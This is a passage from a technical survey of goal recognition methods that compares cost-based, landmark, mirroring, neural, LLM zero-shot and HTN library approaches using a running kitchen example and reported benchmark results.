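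GRAIL needs recordings for every candidate goal, from actors with the same habits as the observed actor. Collecting them involves much of the work of building a plan library, with examples in place of rules. A designer who knew about the park could instead give walking through it a lower cost in the domain model.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Each of these remedies replaces one assumption about how goals lead to actions with another. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an observer must make some such assumption. If the actor may be irrational, the observer can't determine its goals from its behaviour alone, and can't infer how rational it is from that behaviour either.

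Ramírez and Geffner require the constant β to be positive, which means that actors prefer lower-cost plans. With β = −1, the formula describes an actor that prefers higher-cost plans. After fill-kettle and get-teabag, noodles then become the most likely goal, at 0.42, and tea the least likely, at 0.24. The observations are the same whichever sign β has, so they can't establish which sign is correct.

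The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but replies that he has tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes won by accident. An observer can tell the two situations apart only by knowing about the prize money and the child, which the moves don't show.

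The argument is less damaging to goal recognition than it may sound, because the observer already has a list of candidate goals and a domain model, and can add a belief about how careful people are with their time. It can check that belief against past cases in which it knows what the actor wanted, but somebody must have learned what the actor wanted by other means, such as asking.

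## Landmarks and language models as substitutes for repeated planning

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula takes two planner runs for every goal. Each new observation changes both planning problems, so an online observer has to solve them again. Over a whole sequence the planner runs

2 × goals × observations

times. For the three kitchen goals and the four actions of making tea, that is 24 runs. For the 20 words in block-words and ten observed moves it is 400, which would take nearly nine minutes at the speed LAMA reached in that domain when it stopped at its first plan.

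### Goal mirroring

Goal mirroring, the method in Vered and Kaminka's *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017), needs at most goals × (observations + 1) runs, which is 15 for the tea example and 220 for the word example. It extends a method that they published with Sivan Biham in 2016. They dropped the plan that avoids the observations, partly because they wanted to recognize movement through continuous space, and no off-the-shelf motion planner could find a path that may touch some of the observed points but not all of them.

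1. Before the first observation, the planner finds the best path from the start to each goal.
2. After each observation, the observer joins everything it has seen into one path and uses that path as the beginning of every candidate plan.
3. The planner supplies only the rest, from the last observed point to each goal.
4. The observer divides the cost of the best path by the cost of the combined one. The ratio is 1 if the actor has wasted nothing on the way to that goal, and lower otherwise. Dividing each ratio by their sum gives probabilities.

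These are the same two costs that Masters and Sardina subtract in their simpler formula. In the kitchen example, filling the kettle and fetching a teabag have a cost of 2. Finishing the tea adds 2, and the total of 4 equals the cost of the best plan for tea, so its ratio is 1. The total for coffee would be 6, compared with 5 for its best plan, and the total for noodles would be 5, compared with 3. The probabilities are 0.41 for tea, 0.34 for coffee and 0.25 for noodles, in the same order as under the 2010 formula but closer together.

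If the actor then boils the kettle and pours, the probability of tea rises to 0.45, whereas under the 2010 formula it didn't change. Mirroring assumes that the observer saw everything the actor did, so it rules out the possibility that the actor fetched a filter unseen. The same assumption is a weakness when a poor camera misses actions. If the observer misses fill-kettle, the candidate plans begin with boiling an empty kettle, which the domain model doesn't allow.

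Vered and Kaminka add two shortcuts. With the first, the observer calls the planner again only if the new observation is closer to the path predicted for another goal than to the path predicted for the leading goal. With the second, the observer permanently drops a goal once the actor's heading differs from that goal's predicted path by more than 120 degrees. They tested both on 220 navigation problems in a three-dimensional environment. The table includes convergence, which measures how early the observer settles on the true goal. Suppose an observer names the true goal after the first of six observations, a wrong one after the next two, and the true one after the last three. It ranks the true goal first 4/6 of the time, but its convergence is 3/6 because it settles on that goal only for the last three observations.

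| Version | Planner runs | Planning time, seconds | True goal first | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirroring | 265 | 105 | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Replan only when needed | 149 | 50 | 33.9% | 25.4% |
| Drop unlikely goals | 151 | 75 | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Both shortcuts | 91 | 36 | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| Never replan | 9 | 7 | 9.5% | 6.8% |

The observer was more accurate when it did less work, which Vered and Kaminka attribute to having fewer wrong goals left to distort the ranking. The advantage shrank when they used 19 goals and placed some close together. With both shortcuts, the observer then ranked the true goal first 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for full mirroring. Dropping goals is also risky, because if an actor turns away from its goal to get around an obstacle or to mislead, the observer permanently removes that goal from the list.

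Even modestly accurate goal recognition can help a teammate. In a simulated football game, one robot had to take up a position that depended on where another was heading. It needed 8.8 seconds on average if it knew the destination in advance and 22.6 if it waited for the other robot to arrive. When it used mirroring to infer the destination, it needed 15.7, about halfway between.

Mirroring is much slower in domains made of discrete actions. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) reports an average of 195.7 planner runs per problem for blocks-world, with 20 goals and about nine observations, which is almost exactly the number the formula predicts. These runs took 117 seconds, while a recognizer that used landmarks took half a second and never called a planner.

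### Scoring goals by their landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that occurs in every plan for a given goal. Planners use landmarks to guide their search. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to check how much of what a goal requires has already happened.

An action is a landmark for a goal if removing it makes the goal unreachable. The actor can't make tea without get-teabag, so get-teabag is a landmark for tea. Fill-kettle isn't one, because the actor can still heat the water in the jug. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so Pereira and colleagues use an older algorithm in which actions never make facts false, which makes landmarks quick to check. Every landmark it finds is real, but it may miss some. The algorithm runs once for each goal, and each later observation is only compared with the stored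 lists.

Tea has two landmark actions, get-teabag and pour. Coffee has three: get-filter, get-grounds and pour. Noodles have only get-noodles, because the kettle and microwave methods share no other action. The simplest score is the share of a goal's landmarks that the observer has seen.

| Observed so far | Tea | Coffee | Noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| then get-teabag | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
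| then boil-kettle | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| then pour | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Pour is weaker evidence of the goal than get-teabag, since both drinks need it. Pereira and colleagues' second score, landmark uniqueness, gives each landmark a weight of 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. Get-teabag keeps a weight of 1, and pour drops to 1/2. Tea then scores 1/1.5, or 2/3, once get-teabag is observed, and coffee scores only 0.5/2.5, or 1/5, after the final pour.

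The published programs count landmark facts instead of actions, which gives them somewhat more evidence. Every plan for tea or coffee makes hot-cupful true, by one method or the other, so observing boil-kettle would raise the scores of both drinks. When a landmark occurs that must come after another, the programs also count the earlier one as achieved, even if nobody saw it.

Landmark scores also count facts that were true before the actor did anything. In Pereira and colleagues' example, an actor is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. RED then scores 0.66, BED 0.54 and SAD 0.58. With uniqueness weights, the scores are 0.58, 0.42 and 0.44. RED is the true goal, but the two moves provide no reason to prefer it to BED, because both words need E on D and every plan for either contains both moves. The 2010 formula would therefore give the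 moves a likelihood of 1 under either goal. RED scores higher than BED because block R was clear on the table at the start.

Pereira and colleagues prove that if the observer sees every action correctly, no goal can score higher than the true one, though others may tie with it. The proof assumes that no candidate goal is part of another. It doesn't cover the case where an observer most needs help, when some observations are missing.

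### What plan costs can tell that landmarks can't

After fill-kettle, the cost formula ranked noodles below the two drinks because using the kettle for noodles takes an extra step, whereas the landmark scores were all 0. Meneguzzi and Pereira describe this kind of method as ignoring most observations and using only their overlap with what each goal requires. An actor's choice among several ways of doing something is never a landmark, so the method discards any information in that choice.

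The score doesn't measure progress or probability either. In the simple version, observing get-noodles once raises the score for noodles from 0 to 1, even though most of the cooking is still to come. Wasted effort doesn't affect the scores, so an actor who first wipes the counter three times gets the same scores as one who goes straight to the teabag. The observer therefore has no warning that its assumptions about the actor may be wrong.

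But it is sometimes better to ignore an observation. The false report of get-filter left tea and coffee tied under the cost formula. Under the landmark score, tea leads by 1/2 to 1/3, because the report satisfies only one of coffee's three landmarks. The landmark score also recognizes a finished cup of tea, which the cost formula did not.

Pereira and colleagues compared their landmark scores with the planning methods in 15 domains. Computing the landmark scores never took more than a second, including the time to extract the landmarks. Ramírez and Geffner's relaxed-plan method took up to 25 seconds, and their 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds, the time limit. The landmark scores were also generally more accurate, but only when the program returned every goal within 10 or 20 percentage points of the best, which makes it easier to include the true one. When 30 percent or fewer of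 the actions were visible, the landmark scores did no better than the planning methods in most domains, because the observer had seen few landmarks.

The test problems may also have been too uniform. Most come from planners that work in similar ways, and each goal usually has a single plan. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five plans for each goal and hid part of each one. In one blocks problem with half of the actions visible, the landmark recognizer found the true goal for only one of the five plans. With a tenth of the actions visible, the share of selected goals that were true was 57 percent when one correct answer out of five was enough and 13 percent when all five had to be correct. With every action visible, the two figures were 95 and 93 percent.

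Part of that fall comes from the measure, since being right five times is harder than being right once. Abdelwahed and colleagues also hid a different random selection of actions in each plan, so the results don't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of which landmarks happened to remain visible. Still, an observer that sees little of the plan can succeed with one actor and fail with another who has the same goal.

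### Recognizers that learn from solved problems

A neural network can also do the heavy computation in advance. GRNet, the system in Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues' *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022), takes the names of the observed actions and estimates how likely each fact in the domain is to be part of the goal. It then adds up the estimates for the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total. It does not need the initial state or the actions' preconditions and effects.

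To build GRNet, Chiari and colleagues trained one network per domain on 55,000 solved problems. They generated these with a planner, so the method still requires planning, but only before there is an actor to observe. With 30 percent of the actions visible, GRNet identified the true goal in 53 to 77 percent of problems, depending on the domain, compared with 39 to 69 percent for landmark uniqueness. It took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, while landmark uniqueness took 1.16. When they trained it on a fifth of the examples in one domain, accuracy fell below 40 percent. A trained network also can't handle an action or fact that was absent from its training. Adding a microwave to a kitchen domain would therefore require new examples and a new network, whereas a designer could add it to the domain model in three lines.

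GRNet gives one answer for a whole sequence of actions. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) describes CLERNet, GRNet's successor for online use, which revises its answer after every action. Serina and colleagues also changed the training examples to label each action with the parts of the goal that it eventually serves. They did this because when an actor is building two towers, picking up a block for one is little evidence about the other.

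Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with ORL, a system that combines mirroring with landmarks, in six domains. The better version of CLERNet ranked the true goal first 59.8 percent of the time, against 52.9 for ORL, and its convergence was 56.0 against 51.1. CLERNet took 6 milliseconds per answer, against 920 for ORL. ORL did better in a domain about satellites, and in two domains it was more accurate after only a tenth of the plan. Serina and colleagues suggest that landmarks supply information that a network can't extract from so few actions.

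A network trained for a whole domain can be less accurate than a method that learns each problem separately. GRAQL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal by trial and error and stores the learned values in tables. On ten small blocks problems, it ranked the true goal first 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.8 percent for CLERNet. On problems with 8 to 11 blocks, it was never right, even after more than an hour of learning on each. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks. It reports results that match the best existing methods in discrete domains and beat them in continuous ones, with less computation and memory.

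Recognizers can also combine planning and learning. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned recognizer for quick answers and a planning method for slower, more careful ones, and reports gains in both speed and accuracy. None of these methods protects the observer from an actor who doesn't behave like those in the examples. *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) tests ORL and CLERNet on actors that hide their goals and on plans that a third party has tampered with. It proposes PAC-OGR, which is meant to repair the manipulated plan before the recognizer interprets it.

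### Language models without training for the task

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about kitchens, deliveries and stacked blocks, so they might recognize goals without landmarks, a planner or special training. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). The prompt contained the domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no solved examples (hence "zero-shot"). The language model had to give every goal a probability, list the goals tied for first place, and then explain its reasoning.

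The experiments used four domains: blocks-world, a campus with two possible student activities, deliveries by truck, and robots that move containers around a dock. The observer saw between 10 and 100 percent of the actions. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among the top-ranked goals, the same rule Ramírez and Geffner used.

That rule favors a model that returns several goals instead of one. On the campus problems with 10 percent of the actions visible, GPT-4o was correct every time, but it returned an average of 1.9 of the 2 possible goals. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which scores a correct answer as 1 divided by the number of goals returned and a wrong answer as 0. GPT-4o's precision on those problems was 53 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The table gives averages over all the problems, first with 10 percent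 of the actions visible and then with 100 percent.

| Recognizer | Accuracy | Precision | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% → 98.8% | 39.4% → 89.1% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% → 96.9% | 27.6% → 94.2% | 4.9 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% → 78.5% | 14.9% → 66.3% | 4.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% → 44.8% | 16.4% → 32.1% | 4.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% → 24.5% | 3.0% → 23.9% | 0.1 → 0.3 |

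With little evidence, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, was much more accurate than landmarks but less precise. In blocks-world it returned an average of 6.6 of about 20 words, and these included the true word 63 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for a random choice of that many. However, six or seven suggestions are of little use to an assistant that has to fetch one thing. With every action visible, GPT-OSS-20B was slightly more precise than landmarks because it produced fewer ties on the blocks and delivery problems.

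Gusmão and colleagues had predicted that language models would compete with landmarks when evidence was scarce, because the models could use general knowledge to judge which goals were likely. They cite GPT-4o, which matched the accuracy of landmarks with a tenth of the actions visible. The precision figures weaken that reading, since GPT-4o needed three times as many guesses to reach the same accuracy. Their other conclusion, that GPT-4o gained almost nothing from additional evidence, is better supported. Its accuracy even fell to between 32 and 38 percent when 30 to 70 percent of the actions were visible.

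The models' explanations show some of what went wrong. GPT-4o gave reasons that contradicted its own probabilities, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 was better at working out which unseen actions must have occurred, but in one problem it derived the wrong final stack of ten blocks even though it was given the whole plan. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, and sometimes it declared the observed sequence impossible because a precondition didn't hold. The prompt contributed to that error by not mentioning that actions might be missing from the record. GPT-OSS-20B handled the same gaps inconsistently, ignoring them in one problem and giving every goal an equal score in another.

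GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, perhaps because it reasoned more before scoring the goals. It generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens, or word fragments, per problem. GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200, and much of that must have been the list of goals and their scores. The prompt asked for scores before explanations, so a model that did little reasoning beforehand had to score the goals almost immediately. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

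The recognition results also don't show whether GPT-OSS-20B would do as well if the blocks and trucks had meaningless names. In planning tests, changing the names has sharply reduced language models' performance, but it doesn't affect a landmark program. The recognition results are from May 2026 and cover only four models and one prompt, and developers have since released stronger models. Speed and cost also matter for an observer that has to answer after every action. In the recognition tests, landmarks took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and cost one or two cents, and GPT-OSS-20B took around two minutes on a single older graphics card.

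## Turning a plan library into a planning problem

Library-based and planner-based recognizers usually differ in both the knowledge they use and how they search, so it is hard to tell which factor explains a difference in their results. Giving a planner the library separates the two factors. Ramírez and Geffner do this in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (written in 2009, published in 2016) by translating a plan library into a problem that an ordinary planner can solve.

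### How an ordinary planner follows a library

The library is an AND/OR graph, with actions as its leaves. An ordinary planner only looks for sequences of actions, so the translation adds three kinds of facts to keep track of open tasks:

- started(*n*, *i*) means that node *n* is open at level *i* of the hierarchy.
- finished(*n*, *i*) means that node *n* is complete, as recorded at level *i*.
- top(*i*) means that the actor is now working at level *i*.

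It also adds actions that open and close tasks. Opening a step moves the work one level deeper, and the planner can do this only when every step that must come earlier is finished. Closing a method requires all its steps to be finished, while closing a task with alternatives requires only one of them. An ordinary action counts as finished as soon as the actor performs it. The planner's goal is to finish the top-level task. For tea, with the fixed-order library and the bookkeeping slightly simplified, it finds this plan:

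```
start make-tea
   start heat-water
      fill-kettle
      boil-kettle
   end heat-water
   get-teabag
   pour
end make-tea
```

Removing the lines that open and close tasks leaves the kettle plan. The observations become extra goals, as in the 2009 method. Ramírez and Geffner set every cost to 0 so that the planner never rejects a library plan for being long. A candidate goal explains the observations if the planner finds any plan for it.

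They conclude that recognition with a library is a special case of recognition with a planner. That is true of the computation, but the translation adds no knowledge about kitchens. In the translated problem, pour requires heat-water and get-teabag to be marked as finished; it doesn't require hot water. The planner still can't explain fill-jug, because no task in the library contains it. A planner's ability to explain unlisted plans comes from a domain model, which a translated library doesn't provide.

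The translation also loses PHATT's ability to switch between unfinished tasks. The planner can work only at the deepest open level, so it can reorder the steps of a task but must finish that task before moving to another. If the actor fetches the teabag between filling the kettle and boiling it, the planner finds no explanation, even with the version of the library that leaves the order free.

### Sentences with missing words

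A context-free grammar is also a library of this kind, so the same translation turns a planner into a parser. This parser can handle input with gaps, whereas ordinary parsers, according to *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, need the complete sequence. When Ramírez and Geffner gave the planner FF the words "Jack my cookie", it supplied the missing verb.

The planner coped well with small libraries and badly with large grammars.

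| Library | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four football strategies | Depth limit of 5 | 0.2 seconds or less |
| Small English grammar | 85 nodes, about 800 planning actions | 0.31 to 0.44 seconds |
| Larger English grammar | 251 nodes, over 10,000 planning actions | About 4.5 minutes for a full sentence, with one failure at the 10-minute limit |
| ATIS-3, a standard test for parsers | Over 6,000 nodes, over 300,000 planning actions | Not attempted |

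With the larger grammar, FF never rejected a non-English string of words within the 10 minutes. It has to rule out every possible derivation to reject a string, but needs to find only one to accept it. This is a serious weakness for recognition, where most candidate goals are wrong and the observer wants to eliminate them.

A grammar can also be recursive, as when a noun phrase includes another noun phrase, so the translation needs a depth limit. In the test with the small grammar, FF found no plan for "the boy under the hill with my cookie ran", although the published rules allow that sentence. Ramírez and Geffner don't mention the discrepancy. Whether the cause was the depth limit or a fault in the encoding, an observer can't treat the planner's failure as proof that a goal is impossible.

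Parsing with a context-free grammar takes polynomial time, while planning is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Ramírez and Geffner reply that many planning problems are easy in practice, and that parsing also becomes intractable once it includes the further constraints of natural language.

### Recognition with tasks and states together

*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) kept the hierarchy and used a planner built for it. An HTN planner starts from a task and splits it into subtasks until only actions are left. Unlike the leaves of a translated library, these actions keep their preconditions and effects. If the household has run out of teabags, an observer using this planner can rule out tea, whereas one with only the library's rules would go on predicting it.

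Forcing the observations into a plan is harder here than in ordinary planning. An HTN planner can't insert an action just because it would be useful, since every action has to come from a task. Adding special copies of the observed actions, as Ramírez and Geffner did, is therefore not enough. Höller and colleagues also change the hierarchy so that the planner can reach the copies. If the observer has seen fill-kettle and get-teabag, the new rules look like this, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

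```
some-goal       →  make-tea | make-coffee | make-noodles
do-fill-kettle  →  fill-kettle | fill-kettle-seen
do-get-teabag   →  get-teabag  | get-teabag-seen
```

Heat-water now contains do-fill-kettle, and make-tea contains do-get-teabag. The planner starts from some-goal, so it chooses a goal and finds a plan for it in a single run. Get-teabag-seen is possible only after fill-kettle-seen, and a final task is possible only after the last observation, so the plan must account for every observation in order.

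If the observer sees everything the actor does, unseen actions can occur only after the observed ones. Under this assumption, the fixed-order library cannot explain fill-kettle followed by get-teabag, because boil-kettle should have come between them. If the observer may have missed some actions, unseen actions can occur anywhere, and the planner explains the sequence as making tea with an unseen boil-kettle.

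Höller and colleagues tested the method on 100 plans from each of two domains. Monroe, a disaster-management domain by Blaylock and Allen, has ten kinds of goal, such as clearing a road or repairing a power line, and nearly 2,000 specific goals once the people and places are filled in. The second domain was a kitchen far larger than the one in this report, whose 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts make more than 1,000 possible meals. The steps of one of these meals can occur in more than 2 × 10³⁷ orders. The planner solved 99 percent of the kitchen problems, with a median time of 3.7 seconds, and 84 percent of the Monroe problems, with a median of 43 seconds.

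In Monroe, the planner usually found the right kind of goal early but often got the details wrong. Much of this error came from one goal, providing temporary heat for a person. The plan restores electricity and turns on the heat at the person's location, but none of its actions mentions the person. If two people are there, no observer could tell which one the heat is for. A library written for recognition has to avoid this ambiguity, although it is harmless in one written for planning.

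Höller and colleagues then deleted a fifth of the observations at random. Accuracy fell when little of the plan was visible but nearly recovered as the observer saw more. The planner also finished less often, solving 85 percent of the kitchen problems and 61 percent of the Monroe problems, even though the researchers had left out the heating goal and given the planner more time. An observer that has to answer every time would therefore be less accurate than the planner was on the problems it solved.

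### Why the cheapest explanation can be the wrong one

Höller and colleagues don't assume that actors are efficient, but their planner tends to find short plans first, and the observer accepts the goal of the first plan found. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can favour the wrong goal. Suppose the small kitchen's library contains both ways of making noodles, the candidate goals are coffee and noodles, and the observer sees fill-kettle. Noodles made with the kettle cost 4 and coffee costs 5, so a planner that minimizes cost returns noodles. But fill-kettle is better evidence for coffee, because the kettle is the cheapest way to make coffee, while an actor who wanted noodles could have used the microwave at a cost of 3.

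Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference avoids this mistake, and Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to task hierarchies. They model behaviour in three stages. The actor first chooses a method for each task, then chooses the order of the actions, and the observer sees some or all of what the actor has done so far. The second stage resembles PHATT's pending set, except that an action must also be possible in the current state. For each goal, they compare the probability of a plan that fits the observations with that of a plan that need not fit them. To limit the number of planner runs, they do this only for the first five goals the planner finds.

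The table shows how often each method found the true meal in the large kitchen domain.

| Observations | Method | 20% of plan | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Höller and colleagues | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| | Three-stage model, best goal | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| | Three-stage model, best three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| A fifth missing | Höller and colleagues | 4.0% | 22.0% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
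| | Three-stage model, best goal | 4.9% | 21.8% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| | Three-stage model, best three | 15.0% | 54.4% | 92.2% | 93.4% |

When each method returns one goal, the three-stage model is better early in a fully observed plan and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later results to the test plans, which came from planners that keep costs low. The model's large gains appear only when it can return three goals. After 60 percent of the plan, it had only about three goals left on average, so its top three included nearly all of them. With complete observations and one goal returned, a simpler version that used only cost differences had nearly the same accuracy as Höller and colleagues' method, which suggests that the problem in the coffee example seldom affected those results. With a fifth of the observations missing, the simpler version was more accurate after 40 percent of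 the plan (29.3 percent against 22.0) and slightly more accurate after 60 percent (75.3 against 73.0). The probabilistic methods took 23.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.1 for Höller and colleagues' method.

Zhang and colleagues also show that one stray action can mislead a recognizer. Höller and colleagues' method correctly recognized a plan for spaghetti carbonara, but when the action of putting milk in a second pan was added, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the added action was instead putting spaghetti in a third pan, the method found no explanation. Zhang and colleagues' own model could in principle treat such actions as irrelevant, but only with a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy, and they had no such planner to test.

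### What a library can express and a domain model can't

**Habits.** A library can record that people in a household heat the water before they fetch a teabag, even though nothing about teabags requires it. This partly explains why observing fill-kettle and then get-teabag makes tea certain with the library but gives it a probability of only 0.56 with plan costs, which allow for fetching the teabag first. Making hot water a precondition of get-teabag would rule out that order and raise the probability of tea to 0.65, but the precondition would be false. The rest of the difference arises because the library has no plan in which somebody fetches a teabag and makes coffee, while the planner allows this wasted step at an extra cost of 1.

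**Repetition.** Suppose a host takes out one cup for each guest and later washes exactly that many. A recursive rule can describe this for any number of guests:

```
host-tea  →  get-cup  host-tea  wash-cup
host-tea  →  serve
```

A STRIPS domain model has a fixed set of facts, so it can count only up to the number of cups its designer included. Höller and colleagues explain that, in formal language theory, STRIPS plans form regular languages, while HTN plans can also form some context-sensitive ones. However, a limit of ten cups may be enough for most kitchens, and recognition with unrestricted HTNs is undecidable, which means no program can settle every case.

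**Several goals.** PHATT adds a second goal to an explanation whenever an action requires one. A planner must be given each combination as a candidate goal, and *n* goals can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Combining goals can also expose gaps in the domain model. For tea and coffee together, the lowest-cost plan in the small kitchen puts the teabag and the coffee grounds in place and pours once, at a cost of 6. This plan makes both drinks because the table of actions doesn't require separate cups. The model can't express the goal of making two teas because tea-ready is either true or false. Höller and colleagues' goals are collections of tasks, so they can include make-tea twice and interleave the steps, but every collection must still be listed as a candidate.

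### What the planner can explain and the library can't

A domain model's clearest advantage is that it covers plans nobody wrote down, such as making tea with the microwave jug. The library can't explain that plan, and neither can an HTN planner, because the jug actions are outside its hierarchy.

Unexpected actions cause a similar problem. Farias, Hilgert and colleagues point out in *Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2015) that a recognizer that eliminates plans by matching can discard the right one because of a single unexpected action in the middle. If the recognizer uses plan costs instead, that action raises the cost of each goal but doesn't rule it out, although false observations can still distort the ranking.

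Both families handle missing actions more easily if the recognizer allows gaps. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2022) describes a player of the computer game Minecraft who wants to make bread. The stored plan alternates between harvesting wheat and gathering it from the ground. If the player harvests twice before gathering, the strict version of Höller and colleagues' method finds no match. The version that allows for missed observations would accept the sequence and identify the right goal, but only by assuming an unseen gathering action that didn't happen.

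Rabkina and colleagues compared the strict version with Elexir-MCTS, a grammar-based parser, and RAGeR, which recognizes goals by analogy. They used data from Minecraft and Monroe and varied how much of the actor's internal reasoning the observer could inspect. No method was best in every condition. The HTN planner did well when the observer could inspect much of the reasoning, and the parser did better when the observer could inspect less. All three became less accurate when actions were missing or had the wrong details, but RAGeR's accuracy fell most slowly.

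Neither a plan library nor a domain model lets the observer recognize a goal that isn't on its list. If the actor fills and boils the kettle for a hot-water bottle, PHATT gives tea and coffee 50 percent each, and the 2010 formula gives them 42 percent each and noodles the rest. Both sets of probabilities add up to 100 percent over the listed goals, so the observer has no sign that the real goal is missing.

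### The work of writing it down

The table of twelve actions would work for any household with the same appliances, while the library records one household's habits. A designer can work out most of a domain model by studying the objects, but must study the people to write a plan library.

The way a designer writes the rules can also change the results by accident. Goldman, Kabanza and Bellefeuille, in *Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition* (2010), give an example with two plans. One consists of *a*, followed by *b* and *c* in either order, and the other consists of *d*, *e* and *f* in that order. The actor is pursuing both and has done *a* and *d*. The designer can write the first plan in two ways:

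- A single rule leaves *b* and *c* unordered. The actor can then do *b*, *c* or *e* next, and PHATT gives *b* a probability of 1/3.
- Two alternative rules give the orders *a b c* and *a c b*. The actor has already chosen one of them, so the next action is either *b* or *e*, or else *c* or *e*. The probability of *b* is then 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

Both versions allow the same sequences of actions. Kabanza and Bellefeuille ran into the problem while writing a library for the strategy game StarCraft and were convinced it was a bug. Goldman, one of PHATT's designers, also took a while to see the cause. PHATT treats choices as equally likely unless the designer gives it other probabilities, so even tidying up a library can change PHATT's predictions. The researchers suggest generating sample behaviour from a library and comparing it with recorded behaviour.

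### Learning libraries and domain models

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) try to reduce this labour in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* by using a language model to help a program learn HTN methods. The language model solves small problems and marks which actions accomplish which task. After a symbolic check confirms that the actions work, the program turns each solution into a series of exercises, from the simplest tasks to the whole problem, and learns a method from each.

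They tested this in four domains, including Mystery, a transport domain with its familiar words replaced. Without the exercises, the program had to query the language model whenever it met an unfamiliar task. It used up its 30 queries and failed on medium and large problems in Mystery and in a factory domain. With the exercises, it learned beforehand most of the methods it needed. Exercises designed by a human expert still worked best, because the program then needed no further queries.

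The designer must still supply the actions, as well as the preconditions and effects of every task. The learned methods also leave a gap for recognition, because they describe ways a task can be done but don't record which way a particular person does it. That record is the main thing a library adds to a domain model.

Programs can also learn domain models from recorded behaviour. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) describes a method for records that leave out some of the objects involved in each action. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, extend this work to records with only partial information about both actions and states. They prove under what conditions a program can recover a domain equivalent to the original. These guarantees are valuable to an observer that relies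 on small differences in cost, but the records must always include certain details of each action.

A language model can also write the domain model from a description in ordinary language, usually in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a system that corrects the generated model using feedback from known plans and landmarks, so it needs examples from a correct model. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a test with 23 domains that checks whether the resulting plans can be carried out, but does not claim that the generated models are equivalent to the originals.

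A kitchen model without the three jug actions would pass such a test, because all its plans work, but an observer using it couldn't explain microwave-jug. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Silveira and Martins, 2026) found that a generated problem can be solvable and still misstate the initial state or the goal. A recognizer using such a model would return answers with high confidence, but for the wrong problem.

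### What human observers seem to do

People may use both kinds of knowledge. In *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, Shify Treger and Gal Kaminka compared recognition methods with data from an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush. Thirty people watched a robot arm move at a fixed speed towards one of two equally distant targets. Each person saw the same 14 paths in random order, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. They had to press a key as soon as they thought they knew the target, and couldn't change their answer.

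People responded fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other target. For one target this was the straight path, and for the other it was the most curved. People were slowest when the path at first overlapped with a path to the other target, although they saw only one path at a time.

Treger and Kaminka simulated the 14 paths and recorded when each algorithm settled on the right target. They then measured how well these points matched the average human response times, using R², the share of the variation in the human times that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

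| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Legibility, a measure of how clearly a motion reveals its target | 0.05 |
| Three cost-based methods | 0.39 |
| Library and planner combined, all 14 paths stored | 0.69 |
| Library and planner combined, observed path left out | 0.80 |

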